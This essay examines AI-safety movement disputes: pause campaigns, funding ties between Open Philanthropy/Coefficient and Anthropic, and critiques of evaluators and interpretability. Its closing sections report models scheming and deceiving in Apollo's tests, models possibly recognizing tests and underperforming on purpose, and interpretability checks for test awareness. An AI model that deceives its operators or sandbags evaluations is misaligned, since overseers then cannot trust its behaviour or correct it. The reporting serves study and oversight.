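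Another forum user withdrew an accusation that PauseAI had interrupted a talk with cries of murder, after a friend explained that the protesters came from Stop AI. Elmore said she had thrown Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and stage disruptive stunts. The correction clears PauseAI, but the mix-up also gives the LessWrong writer some support, because if a regular reader of the EA Forum confuses the two groups, a congressional aide may too.

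Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could firmly associate AI safety with the left just when it needs support from both parties. She allowed that it might instead prompt Republicans to think harder about governing AI. Elmore sees the same danger from the right, and feared in 2023 that Trump might take up the slogan.

An OpenAI employee worried more about what activism would do to AI safety researchers. He supported some public advocacy, but feared that the field would become like the environmentalists who oppose nuclear power and carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the "real" problem. He thought safety researchers might then turn against their own most productive work. A commenter replied that a movement like environmentalism could also win laws, international cooperation and hundreds of billions of dollars for research. Another participant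 in the 2023 pause debate, who favored a pause triggered by tests of what models can do, thought public pressure would lead companies to put their effort into looking good.

The complaint about PauseAI as an organization is more practical. An anonymous commenter who had worked on policy consultations told Eevee that PauseAI's leaders lacked experience in Washington, and that two well-connected professionals would be a better use of the money than a group of junior people. Elverlin said he would welcome such a team. Colbourn thought the difficulty was finding experienced people willing to push wholeheartedly for a pause. An amateurish image could make this harder by putting off the people who might improve it.

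Elmore similarly complained, while raising money for 2026, that effective altruists would not come to her protests and that they then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. This is a fair answer to anyone who did both. One supporter of PauseAI US admitted feeling silly about backing it in public, because these circles attach prestige to technical research and long policy reports but not to protests. But campaigners say they speak for a majority of the public, and a movement with that much support should be able to draw a large crowd without effective altruists. In 2026 only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*. The essay attributes the low numbers partly to how little safety groups have tried to reach the public.

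### Exaggeration and unrelated harms

An official who catches an advocate making one bad argument may discount the good ones. A LessWrong commenter raised this concern about PauseAI's website, which proposed that governments approve every training run for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The commenter could have trained a model of that size personally. The site also proposed blocking models expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unless developers could guarantee their safety. Many models had already scored above that without doing harm. The commenter also thought the site's page on risks collected every bad thing anyone had said about AI.

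A defender answered that the thresholds were probably out of date, and that the page on risks introduced newcomers to familiar harms before stranger ones. On the thresholds, the defender conceded the criticism, since a group that asks governments for precise limits has to keep them current. Starting with familiar harms is an ordinary way to teach, and it is honest as long as those harms are real and the organizers do not hide what worries them most.

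A PauseAI supporter in another forum exchange suggested doing that by telling artists who have lost work to AI that extinction is one's main concern, then offering an alliance. The same person argued that only emotional appeals persuade large numbers of people, and that an "epistemically questionable" mass movement for pandemic preparedness would probably have been very helpful before Covid. Governance staff who hear this may reasonably wonder how careful a successful pause movement would be with the facts.

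Matrice Jacobine, another critic who answered Eevee, warned that campaigners who allied with copyright lobbyists and environmentalists would end up fighting image generators, which hardly anyone thinks could cause extinction. These campaigners might even strengthen the largest companies, which can afford to license data, at the expense of independent researchers who depend on open collections of data.

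The Sanders bill illustrates the worry. Purser writes in Asterisk that the moratorium would last until Congress had provided for government review of AI products before release, but also for job protection, limits on electricity bills, union labor and local vetoes over data centers. Sanders opened his statement with the environment and power costs and came to AI safety last. His definition of an AI data center would also cover sites that mainly serve ordinary cloud computing.

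A forum commenter named Jason gave the best answer to this charge. He argued that if safety advocates are so weak that a coalition would ignore their priorities, they are also unlikely to beat the AI companies alone, and rules that slow AI for somebody else's reasons may be the most they can get. His argument holds only if slowing AI in general reduces the risk of catastrophe. Leicht thinks it often would not, because allies with larger constituencies would bargain away the measures that matter, such as limits on what companies develop internally or on chip exports.

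### How a pause could backfire

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose distinguished the pause campaigners would impose by magic from the one real governments would pass. She expected governments to restrict model training but not chip research, because chips have so many other uses. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 16 during a ten-year pause and 256 during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately.

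She feared this compute overhang because a sudden jump would leave researchers less time to find and fix faults, and because older, tested models might be too weak to help check the new ones. Lifting the pause slowly would help, but she doubted politicians would manage it well.

The size of the problem depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, the six months in the 2023 open letter would have added only about 15 percent. Limits on hardware would also reduce the problem, and one LessWrong critic of PauseAI preferred caps on data centers and chip production for this reason. Belrose also objected that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, but this argument is weaker now because a pause that began in 2026 would leave them much more capable systems.

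She also feared that a pause would push the work elsewhere. Illegal labs could rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign employers, and governments outside the pause would compete for investment. Purser cites Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Construction in the region continued, and American companies have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But Singapore was trying to save land and energy, and its example doesn't show that frontier research would move as data center construction did.

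Some campaigners would accept a pause even if some research continued. When a LessWrong commenter warned that a pause would drive research underground, another replied that this would be wonderful, because researchers build on each other's results, and small secret teams that could neither publish nor raise money would advance much more slowly. That argument may hold for criminals, but it is less convincing for a state with a large military research budget, which was the first commenter's main worry.

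Most campaigners answer that they want other countries to stop too. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) called for an agreement among countries and international corporations, and PauseAI asks for a treaty. Under an effective treaty, careful developers would not lose ground to careless ones. A national pause might also be a stopgap while diplomats negotiated. Belrose replied in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that calling a pause a stopgap does not mean a global pause will follow, and that campaigners must consider what happens if none does.

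Leicht expects Congress to pass a domestic moratorium and put off the treaty, whatever campaigners asked for, because politicians can campaign on a moratorium at the next election. The treaty is the hardest part of any pause, and the pause's safety depends on it. Karnofsky was less pessimistic in *We're Not Ready*, where he thought a national limit could do good even without a treaty.

The backfire argument is therefore strong against a long national pause that does not address chips, but much weaker against the treaty that campaigners request. To use it against the campaigners, a critic must also accept Leicht's prediction that asking for the treaty will lead to such a pause. The Sanders bill gives that prediction some support, because it would begin with a national moratorium and rely on export controls to stop the work from moving abroad.

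## Whether money and personal ties have captured governance groups

In the 2023 forum debate, Elmore warned that a safety movement that depended on the AI industry for money and jobs might end up serving it. Some campaigners now say this has happened. Their most specific charge is that Anthropic has captured Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. They say policy groups and researchers who need its grants therefore avoid anything that would stop Anthropic from building stronger models.

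Critics describe several channels of influence. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, married Anthropic's president and later took a job at the company. Critics also say that safety researchers hope to work at Anthropic and that nonprofits hope for donations from its newly rich staff.

Other critics use the same ties to make nearly the opposite charge. They consider extinction a speculative worry, and say that Open Philanthropy has spread it through Washington to the companies' benefit. They think the governance groups say too much about the danger, rather than too little as campaigners claim, so evidence for one charge may count against the other.

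### Grants, shares and a marriage

The ties began with OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting it $30 million over three years, mainly to gain influence, as *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the companies most worth getting close to, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on the grant.

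In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing conflict-of-interest disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones from its website. Its staff still considered such conflicts internally.

People still argue about what the $30 million grant did. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky was almost certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. This person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of funding and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. Another participant wondered whether it would have achieved enough by then to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. If not, the grant, which came from a donor worried about AI, helped start the race that campaigners want to stop.

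Amodei, his sister and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round that year, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and would put any returns back into philanthropy (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023). By then Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. A spokesperson said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

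Tallinn's position is unusual because he also pays for much of the campaign to restrict AI. He wrote on LessWrong that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety. He argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and that he can give more away when he is richer. He also thinks his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares should do well. He admitted that investing might signal approval, and said he was worried enough about this at the time to discuss it with Soares and Yudkowsky.

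Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He too wanted to avoid signaling approval, but he also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn's promise to give the proceeds away does not fully answer the worry about bias, because a donor who plans to spend all the money on safety still has more to spend if Anthropic succeeds.

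Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, and Carlsmith, who also had ties to Open Philanthropy, joined that November. In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's founders promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they named no recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the Substack newsletter Inside the Black Box, estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, based on the founders' reported stakes in the company. The essay predicts that much of the money will pass through grantmakers the founders already know, because hardly anyone else could handle such sums.

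This expectation may influence nonprofits more than any past grant has. In September 2026 Ben Smith of Semafor interviewed Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, for *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Smith called Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic's executives and wrote that people expected it to become one of the two main channels for the coming donations. Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and that he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's staff would give through Coefficient. But in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he had written that the AI boom seemed likely to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and that Coefficient was preparing to grow in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff, whatever it has received from them so far.

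### How much of the field depends on one funder

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* is also a source for the claim in this dispute that Coefficient and its predecessor have given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of all the money in the field. But the essay later gives $336 million as the total for all causes since 2011. It also describes the founders' $37.8 billion pledge as roughly seven times that amount, when it is more than a hundred times as large.

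The figure is also out of date. Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by around 2023, out of some $2.8 billion for all its causes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 directory of donors, counted 226 grants in Coefficient's public database for 2025 alone, totaling about $400 million. This total excludes unpublished grants and may include a few that are not strictly about AI.

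Coefficient gave a little over 70 percent of the 2025 total from all donors in the directory. The directory covers only philanthropic funders, so this share would be smaller if government and company spending were included. It also omits the Future of Life Institute. Even so, the critics' figure of 30 to 40 percent understates how much nonprofits working on AI safety depend on one grantmaker. For example, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI four grants worth about $4.4 million between November 2024 and February 2025, according to the funder's list for the *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

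In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient admitted that it and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, provided a large share of the field's philanthropy, and it asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It wrote that many of its best grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any one source, and that it had sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them achieve this.

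More donors are arriving, though not all are independent of the industry. Under the directory's estimates for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to a little over half. One of the biggest new donors is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI. It plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and the directory estimates that about $250 million of this will go to AI safety.

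### The Horizon fellows

The best-known investigation of these ties came from people who thought the governance groups talked about extinction too much. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022 with a grant of nearly $3 million. Horizon's AI and biosecurity fellows worked for the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer write AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI.

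Horizon was part of a larger network. Open Philanthropy had given the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. In September, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had received $97 million in two grants and depended on Open Philanthropy for nearly all its money.

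Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on laws that could enrich their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy seemed to be using Horizon to hide where the fellows came from. The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared instead that fellows would shift Congress's attention from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, to licenses that only large companies could afford.

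Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program had no policy goals, did not ask applicants whether they believed in long-term risks from AI and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it said applicants did not need a particular worldview. The document shows that Open Philanthropy hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, but it is not evidence that any fellow wrote a law to please a company.

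Levine also disputed the claim about licenses, arguing that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most and would exempt smaller developers whose models were less dangerous. Whether he is right depends on where a law sets the threshold. A law that covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would affect very few small companies. A lower threshold would hurt small companies more than large ones, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more revenue.

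The critics in Politico's reporting expected the fellows to talk too much about extinction. Alfour complained in 2026 that a policy specialist who joined a think tank would almost never mention extinction to officials. Both criticisms can be right only if they apply to different people or different years.

The argument about licenses has lasted longer than the 2023 proposals. Scott Alexander called it the most popular of the theories he set out to refute in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). According to this theory, companies warn of disaster so that governments will trust only a few large developers and ban the rest. Smith also found that Coefficient's links with effective altruism had made it a target for people in the industry who think fears about AI are overblown. So pause campaigners who attack the funder's ties to Anthropic use some of the same material as people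 who want no AI safety laws.

### Elmore's charge against Open Philanthropy

In her appeal for 2026 funds, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause as a policy or a campaign goal. She said she now knew that it had refused because it served Anthropic's interests, and that it had lied to her. In a comment under the post, she wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted Anthropic to win.

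Elmore did not repeat the reasons she was given or explain how she had learned of the hidden motive. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have replied to her in public. The closest thing to an answer is Levine's 2023 statement to Politico that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the organization, its funders or its grantees. A forum user who replied to Elmore noted that a funder that rejects a group may strongly oppose it, or may only have ranked it just below the last group it could afford to fund.

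Karnofsky objected in *We're Not Ready* that a campaign for a full pause might produce only a partial one. Several people with no known stake in Anthropic have made similar arguments, so these arguments are not simply a way to protect the company's interests. But Karnofsky had a stake through his wife, and someone with a stake may find such arguments more convincing. Nobody can settle Elmore's charge without her messages with Open Philanthropy, and even those might not reveal Open Philanthropy's motive.

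### What capture would look like

Staff at governance groups and Anthropic's founders have had friends and concerns in common for more than a decade, so they could agree about policy even if no money were involved. Distinguishing capture from shared belief requires looking at cases where the two would lead to different behavior.

| | If the ties have captured them | If they share beliefs |
|---|---|---|
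| Grants | Coefficient refuses or drops groups that threaten Anthropic | Coefficient refuses plans it expects to fail, whoever they threaten |
| Positions | Grantees soften proposals that Anthropic dislikes | Grantees back what they think will work, even over Anthropic's objections |
| Criticism | Grantees keep their complaints about Anthropic to themselves | Grantees complain in public when they disagree |

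The grants fit the charge of capture best. Open Philanthropy turned Elmore away. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI in October 2017, when MIRI was still doing theoretical research. In 2024, the year MIRI's leaders took up advocacy, Good Ventures stopped making several kinds of grant. One adviser to Tallinn's fund listed grants to the rationality community among them, naming MIRI and LessWrong as examples.

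But the same adviser's list included high-school outreach, research on whether computers could be sentient, and many Republican-leaning think tanks. None of these was obviously in conflict with Anthropic. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center AI policy work, but added that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. Open Philanthropy also said it had helped move other donors' money to some of the organizations Good Ventures had stopped funding. The cuts seem to reflect what a wealthy couple want their names on more than a plan to protect one company, though the difference may not matter much to a small group that loses its grant.

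The case of the Center for AI Safety is harder to interpret. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended what it called an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of the center's work. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* gives the amount as $1,866,559. During that year the center's political arm sponsored SB 1047, which leading AI companies fought. Open Philanthropy cannot have been punishing the center for the bill, since it had decided to leave before the bill existed. The center also opposed the companies while it still had the last of this money, but a funder's departure may free a group to do that, so the case is weak evidence about groups that still hope for a renewal.

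Policy positions are clearer evidence against capture by Anthropic. In 2023 Matheny and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott recommended licenses for advanced AI, as did Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June because he thought it looked like picking winners. Altman supported licensing, so a critic could still say these researchers were serving OpenAI. Alstott gave such critics some encouragement when he sent his proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not yet final.

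Grantees have also criticized Anthropic publicly. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, and a few months later Redwood's head, Buck Shlegeris, said that parts of Bensinger's attack on the candor of Anthropic's leaders were fair. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but still ranks the company first.

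These examples show that accepting a grant doesn't always silence a group. They cannot show how much criticism people have held back, because an employee who drops a paragraph to avoid upsetting a funder leaves no trace. One newcomer to the field wrote on LessWrong that a few people had complained to them that Open Philanthropy, fearing the effect on Anthropic, had made it harder to campaign for AI safety policies. The newcomer gave no names or examples, and another reader asked for some.

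In March 2026, a forum writer proposed a stricter definition of capture, under which a group is captured once it could not afford to publish a finding that threatened its funder, even if it has never wanted to publish one. The writer compared AI safety with medicine, where a research institute paid by a drug company has a problem even if its staff are honest and the drug works. No amount of public criticism can disprove capture in this sense. The definition gives good reason for conflict-of-interest rules and more donors, but it cannot be used to determine whether a particular think tank rejects a pause because of money.

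The same writer predicted that, if the worry is justified, within five years more than 40 percent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits will have come from Anthropic shares, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI will have grown more slowly than the rest. The writer would accept being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

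Career incentives may matter more than grants, because they can influence people without anyone making a threat. Coefficient lists a training program called MATS among its successes. The program's organizers report that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, including at AI companies. Coefficient sees this as putting careful people where decisions are made. A campaigner would add that a young researcher who hopes to join Anthropic has a personal reason not to call for shutting it down. But she may have chosen that career because she already disagreed with a shutdown, so her silence alone cannot show whether her views or her career plans came first.

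### The campaigners' own donors

Pause groups also depend on a few rich donors, some of whom have money in AI. Elmore has said that PauseAI US receives grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's money comes from Tallinn, one of Anthropic's most important early investors, so he helps pay for a group that wants Anthropic to stop. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, and Tallinn wrote that the institute's policy on investing in AI resembled his own.

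PauseAI US received a grant from Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, yet it is plainly not Anthropic's ally. An investor's money is therefore not enough to capture a group. Tallinn wants governments to impose speed limits on AI, require off-switches and hold developers liable for harm, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. He funds people who already want something similar, and Elmore did not have to change her views to get his grant.

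Coefficient may influence governance groups by funding people who already agree with it rather than by changing anyone's mind. This is the most plausible version of the charge, and it doesn't require lies or secret instructions. Researchers who reject a pause find it easier to get salaries and assistants, and soon they make up most of the experts an official is likely to meet. This would do little harm if donors on each side gave similar amounts, but Tallinn's fund gave about $35 million in 2025, compared with Coefficient's $400 million. One grant to GovAI in February 2025 was almost $3 million, while PauseAI US budgeted $440,000 for a whole year.

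Elmore thinks her group is healthier because it has several donors. But it too has reasons not to offend them, and few campaigners have objected as loudly to Tallinn's Anthropic shares as to Moskovitz's.

### Whether the fear is a corporate plot

Alexander's essay addresses the charge that AI companies invented or inflated the danger for profit. He says that people who believe this give three main motives: companies might want to make their products sound powerful, distract the public from harms such as plagiarism, or get governments to ban their smaller rivals.

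He first answers that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

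Alexander also shows that the leaders who give these warnings had the same fears before they had companies to promote. In 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he was debating with Yudkowsky how to survive superintelligence. In 2017 he hired an adviser at OpenAI, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. Alexander thinks the supposed plots would have been very stupid in any case.

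This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere, and it weakens the theory that governance groups spread it on the industry's behalf. It does not answer the pause campaigners, most of whom already believe that Amodei is frightened and complain that he and his friends ask for less than their fears would justify. A sincere person can still be captured, because someone who has feared AI since 2013, and whose relatives and savings are at the company he considers most careful, may honestly conclude that this company should be the last to stop.

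Some of Alexander's evidence even helps the campaigners. Amodei's friendships with people who later gave out grants date from the same years as his fears, so those ties are as old as his sincere concern. Kokotajlo's $2 million shows how much speaking freely can cost an employee. Alexander can name people who were willing to accept that cost, but nobody knows how many others kept quiet and kept their shares.

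## Whether evaluators and interpretability researchers lend companies false credibility

Third-party evaluators need access to models before their release, which only AI companies can give them. Campaigners say that evaluators lend the companies their credibility in return. A company that lets METR or Apollo Research examine a model can tell officials that outside experts have checked it, and then release the model as it had already planned. Critics make a similar charge against interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

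Evaluators report what a model did in particular tests. They might ask it to break into a computer, or put it in a situation where it could succeed by deceiving its operators, and record how often it breaks in or deceives them. Interpretability researchers make claims about the model's inner workings. They record the numbers that pass through the network as it runs and look for a pattern that accompanies some concept. They may then suppress the pattern to see whether the model behaves differently.

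Evaluations and interpretability research can both reassure people without making a model safer. "We found no dangerous ability in these tests" can reach a legislator as "experts say it is safe", although the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says it does not aim to call any system safe. Even an accurate report can mislead. One reader of *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a 2026 attack on evaluators, pointed out that an official who hears that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe may stop worrying about the next model. Having safety researchers may also embolden a company to build faster.

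### Safetywashing

In the LessWrong post *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) named this problem by analogy with "greenwashing". His example was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. He noted that greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people doing it are sincere. He expected the same behavior in AI safety as more money entered the field. He complained that one new company already described training a network to use every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence". One reader of the post remembered often hearing the word "safetywashing" while working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may have spread it rather than invented it.

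Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied by proposing that researchers who claimed a paper reduced the risk of catastrophe fill in a questionnaire explaining how. Another commenter feared that the questionnaires would make safetywashing worse, because for almost any AI paper, somebody can imagine a situation in which it helps. By January 2023 the word had become part of the argument for a pause. A reader of *Beware safety washing* accused the leading companies of "existential safety washing", arguing that their safety teams had placated people who should have been calling for a moratorium.

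Hendrycks and his colleagues later tried measurement instead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that developers cite as evidence of safety. They wanted to know whether these benchmarks measured anything besides a model's general ability, and worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that all 12 had the same average and spread.
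2. They reduced each model's 12 scores to a single "capabilities score". A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, and a technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates strong models from weak ones. If b₁ to b₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models.
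3. They ranked the models by capabilities score, ranked them again by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means that the order is identical, zero means that the rankings are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability. The correlation was 82.2 percent for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognizes everyday moral considerations, and 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation with each other of 67.5 percent. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, had a correlation of −66.8 percent, meaning that more capable models tended to do this more.

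If the correlation is high, a company could probably improve its score by training a bigger model, with no extra work on safety, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues criticized Google DeepMind for doing something like this with part of a bias test. The test's designers had included that part as an ordinary comprehension exercise, to contrast with the questions that measured bias.

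A high correlation doesn't show that the quality is worthless or that anybody meant to deceive. It's good for a model to recognize moral considerations, even if every capable model will learn to do so. The correlation also describes differences between models, so a benchmark that is useless for comparing two companies may still be useful for comparing two techniques on one model. The Brier score is meant to measure whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with plain accuracy across language models was 95.5 percent, because the formula also rewards accuracy. A measure without that part had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random marks would have a correlation near zero.

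The study is less damaging to METR and Apollo than the word "safetywashing" suggests, because much of their work tests for dangerous abilities, and more capable models look worse on such tests. In the study's test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, the correlation between safety and general ability was −87.5 percent. A company can't make its model look safer on that test just by making it more capable, unless the model becomes capable enough to hide what it knows. Redwood Research's *SOTA alignment assessments don't strongly* raises the related worry that models probably recognize current tests of their ability to act covertly and could underperform on purpose. It also argues that companies overstate the reliability of their checks on models' aims, and that METR broadly shares the companies' view, though with more doubt.

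Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks. The charge that interpretability gives companies cover therefore rests on other evidence.

### Looking inside the network

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of that charge in an August 2023 LessWrong post called *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He rejected nearly all the reasons people gave for expecting the field to reduce risk. He argued that researchers were far from able to detect deception by inspecting a network, and that simpler tests of behavior might find it sooner. He also warned that the research could give people a false sense of control, and thought too many newcomers were choosing it.

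Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had written the list of reasons that Segerie started from. By May 2025 he too thought that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He defended it as one useful layer of protection among several, and argued that tests of behavior would not be reliable either. That March his team had cut back its work on a popular method for splitting a network's activity into recognizable concepts, after simpler techniques did better at spotting harmful requests. The team published that result, which it would have had little reason to do if its main purpose were to improve Google's image.

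Dario Amodei was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay. He admitted that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, but he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. That goal could reassure officials that developers will understand their systems in time, although Amodei himself thought extremely powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or 2027.

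Anthropic has since used interpretability to check its own tests. In an audit it described in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, its researchers suppressed a pattern that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested. If a model behaves worse without that pattern, its good behavior in ordinary tests is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. The researchers also suppressed random patterns for comparison, because interfering with any part of a network may change what it does. On LessWrong, Thomas Kwa hoped that careful comparisons could separate the loss of test awareness from a general loss of ability, but he didn't expect the method to work forever.

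Kwa also guessed that Apollo had not had access to the model's internals. If so, Apollo could not have repeated the check on its own results. Interpretability is most open to the charge of lending companies false credibility when only the company can use it, because outsiders then have to take the company's word for the findings.

### The charge against evaluators

Alfour, who had described the "Spectre" the month before, criticized evaluators in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* on 12 March 2026. He named METR, Apollo and the UK's AISI, and thought it plausible that their evaluation work should stop.

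Alfour first complained that the evaluators' tests have no consequences. Apollo's published plan assumed that laws would require outside audits, and action when an audit found something alarming. Alfour wrote that no such laws existed. As far as he knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. He also thought that evaluators had reversed the burden of proof. When experts warn of extinction, he argued, companies should have to show that their research won't cause it, but evaluators let them carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

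Alfour's last complaint was about independence. Companies decide whether evaluators get access, when they get it and how much they must keep secret. Insiders had told him that they could not publicly criticize the companies without losing access. He quoted an interview in which METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, declined to call the work it had done so far meaningful oversight. METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no formal permission to tell anyone if it was worried. He added that Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that two of Apollo's founders had left for a company that uses interpretability to help build AI systems.

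Several commenters answered that such laws exist. One cited the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which requires outside evaluation for the most serious risks. Others said that legislators need working tests to refer to in laws. They argued that if competent evaluators already exist, legislators can make a voluntary test mandatory, but otherwise they must create an agency and hope it works out the details. One commenter drew a comparison with drug regulation in the United States, where manufacturers did not have to prove that their products were safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal.

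That answers the complaint about consequences well, provided that the compulsory tests eventually come. It also partly answers the complaint about the burden of proof, since legislatures decide who bears it. The commenters said less about access. One defended the movement of staff between companies and evaluators, arguing that expertise is scarce and that the same happens in financial regulation, but accepted that fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

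Alfour's point about blocked models is true only in a narrow sense. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of its model Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. Nobody forced the company to do this, which supports Alfour's argument for laws, but the public did learn of Apollo's objection.

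### Payment, access and the right to publish

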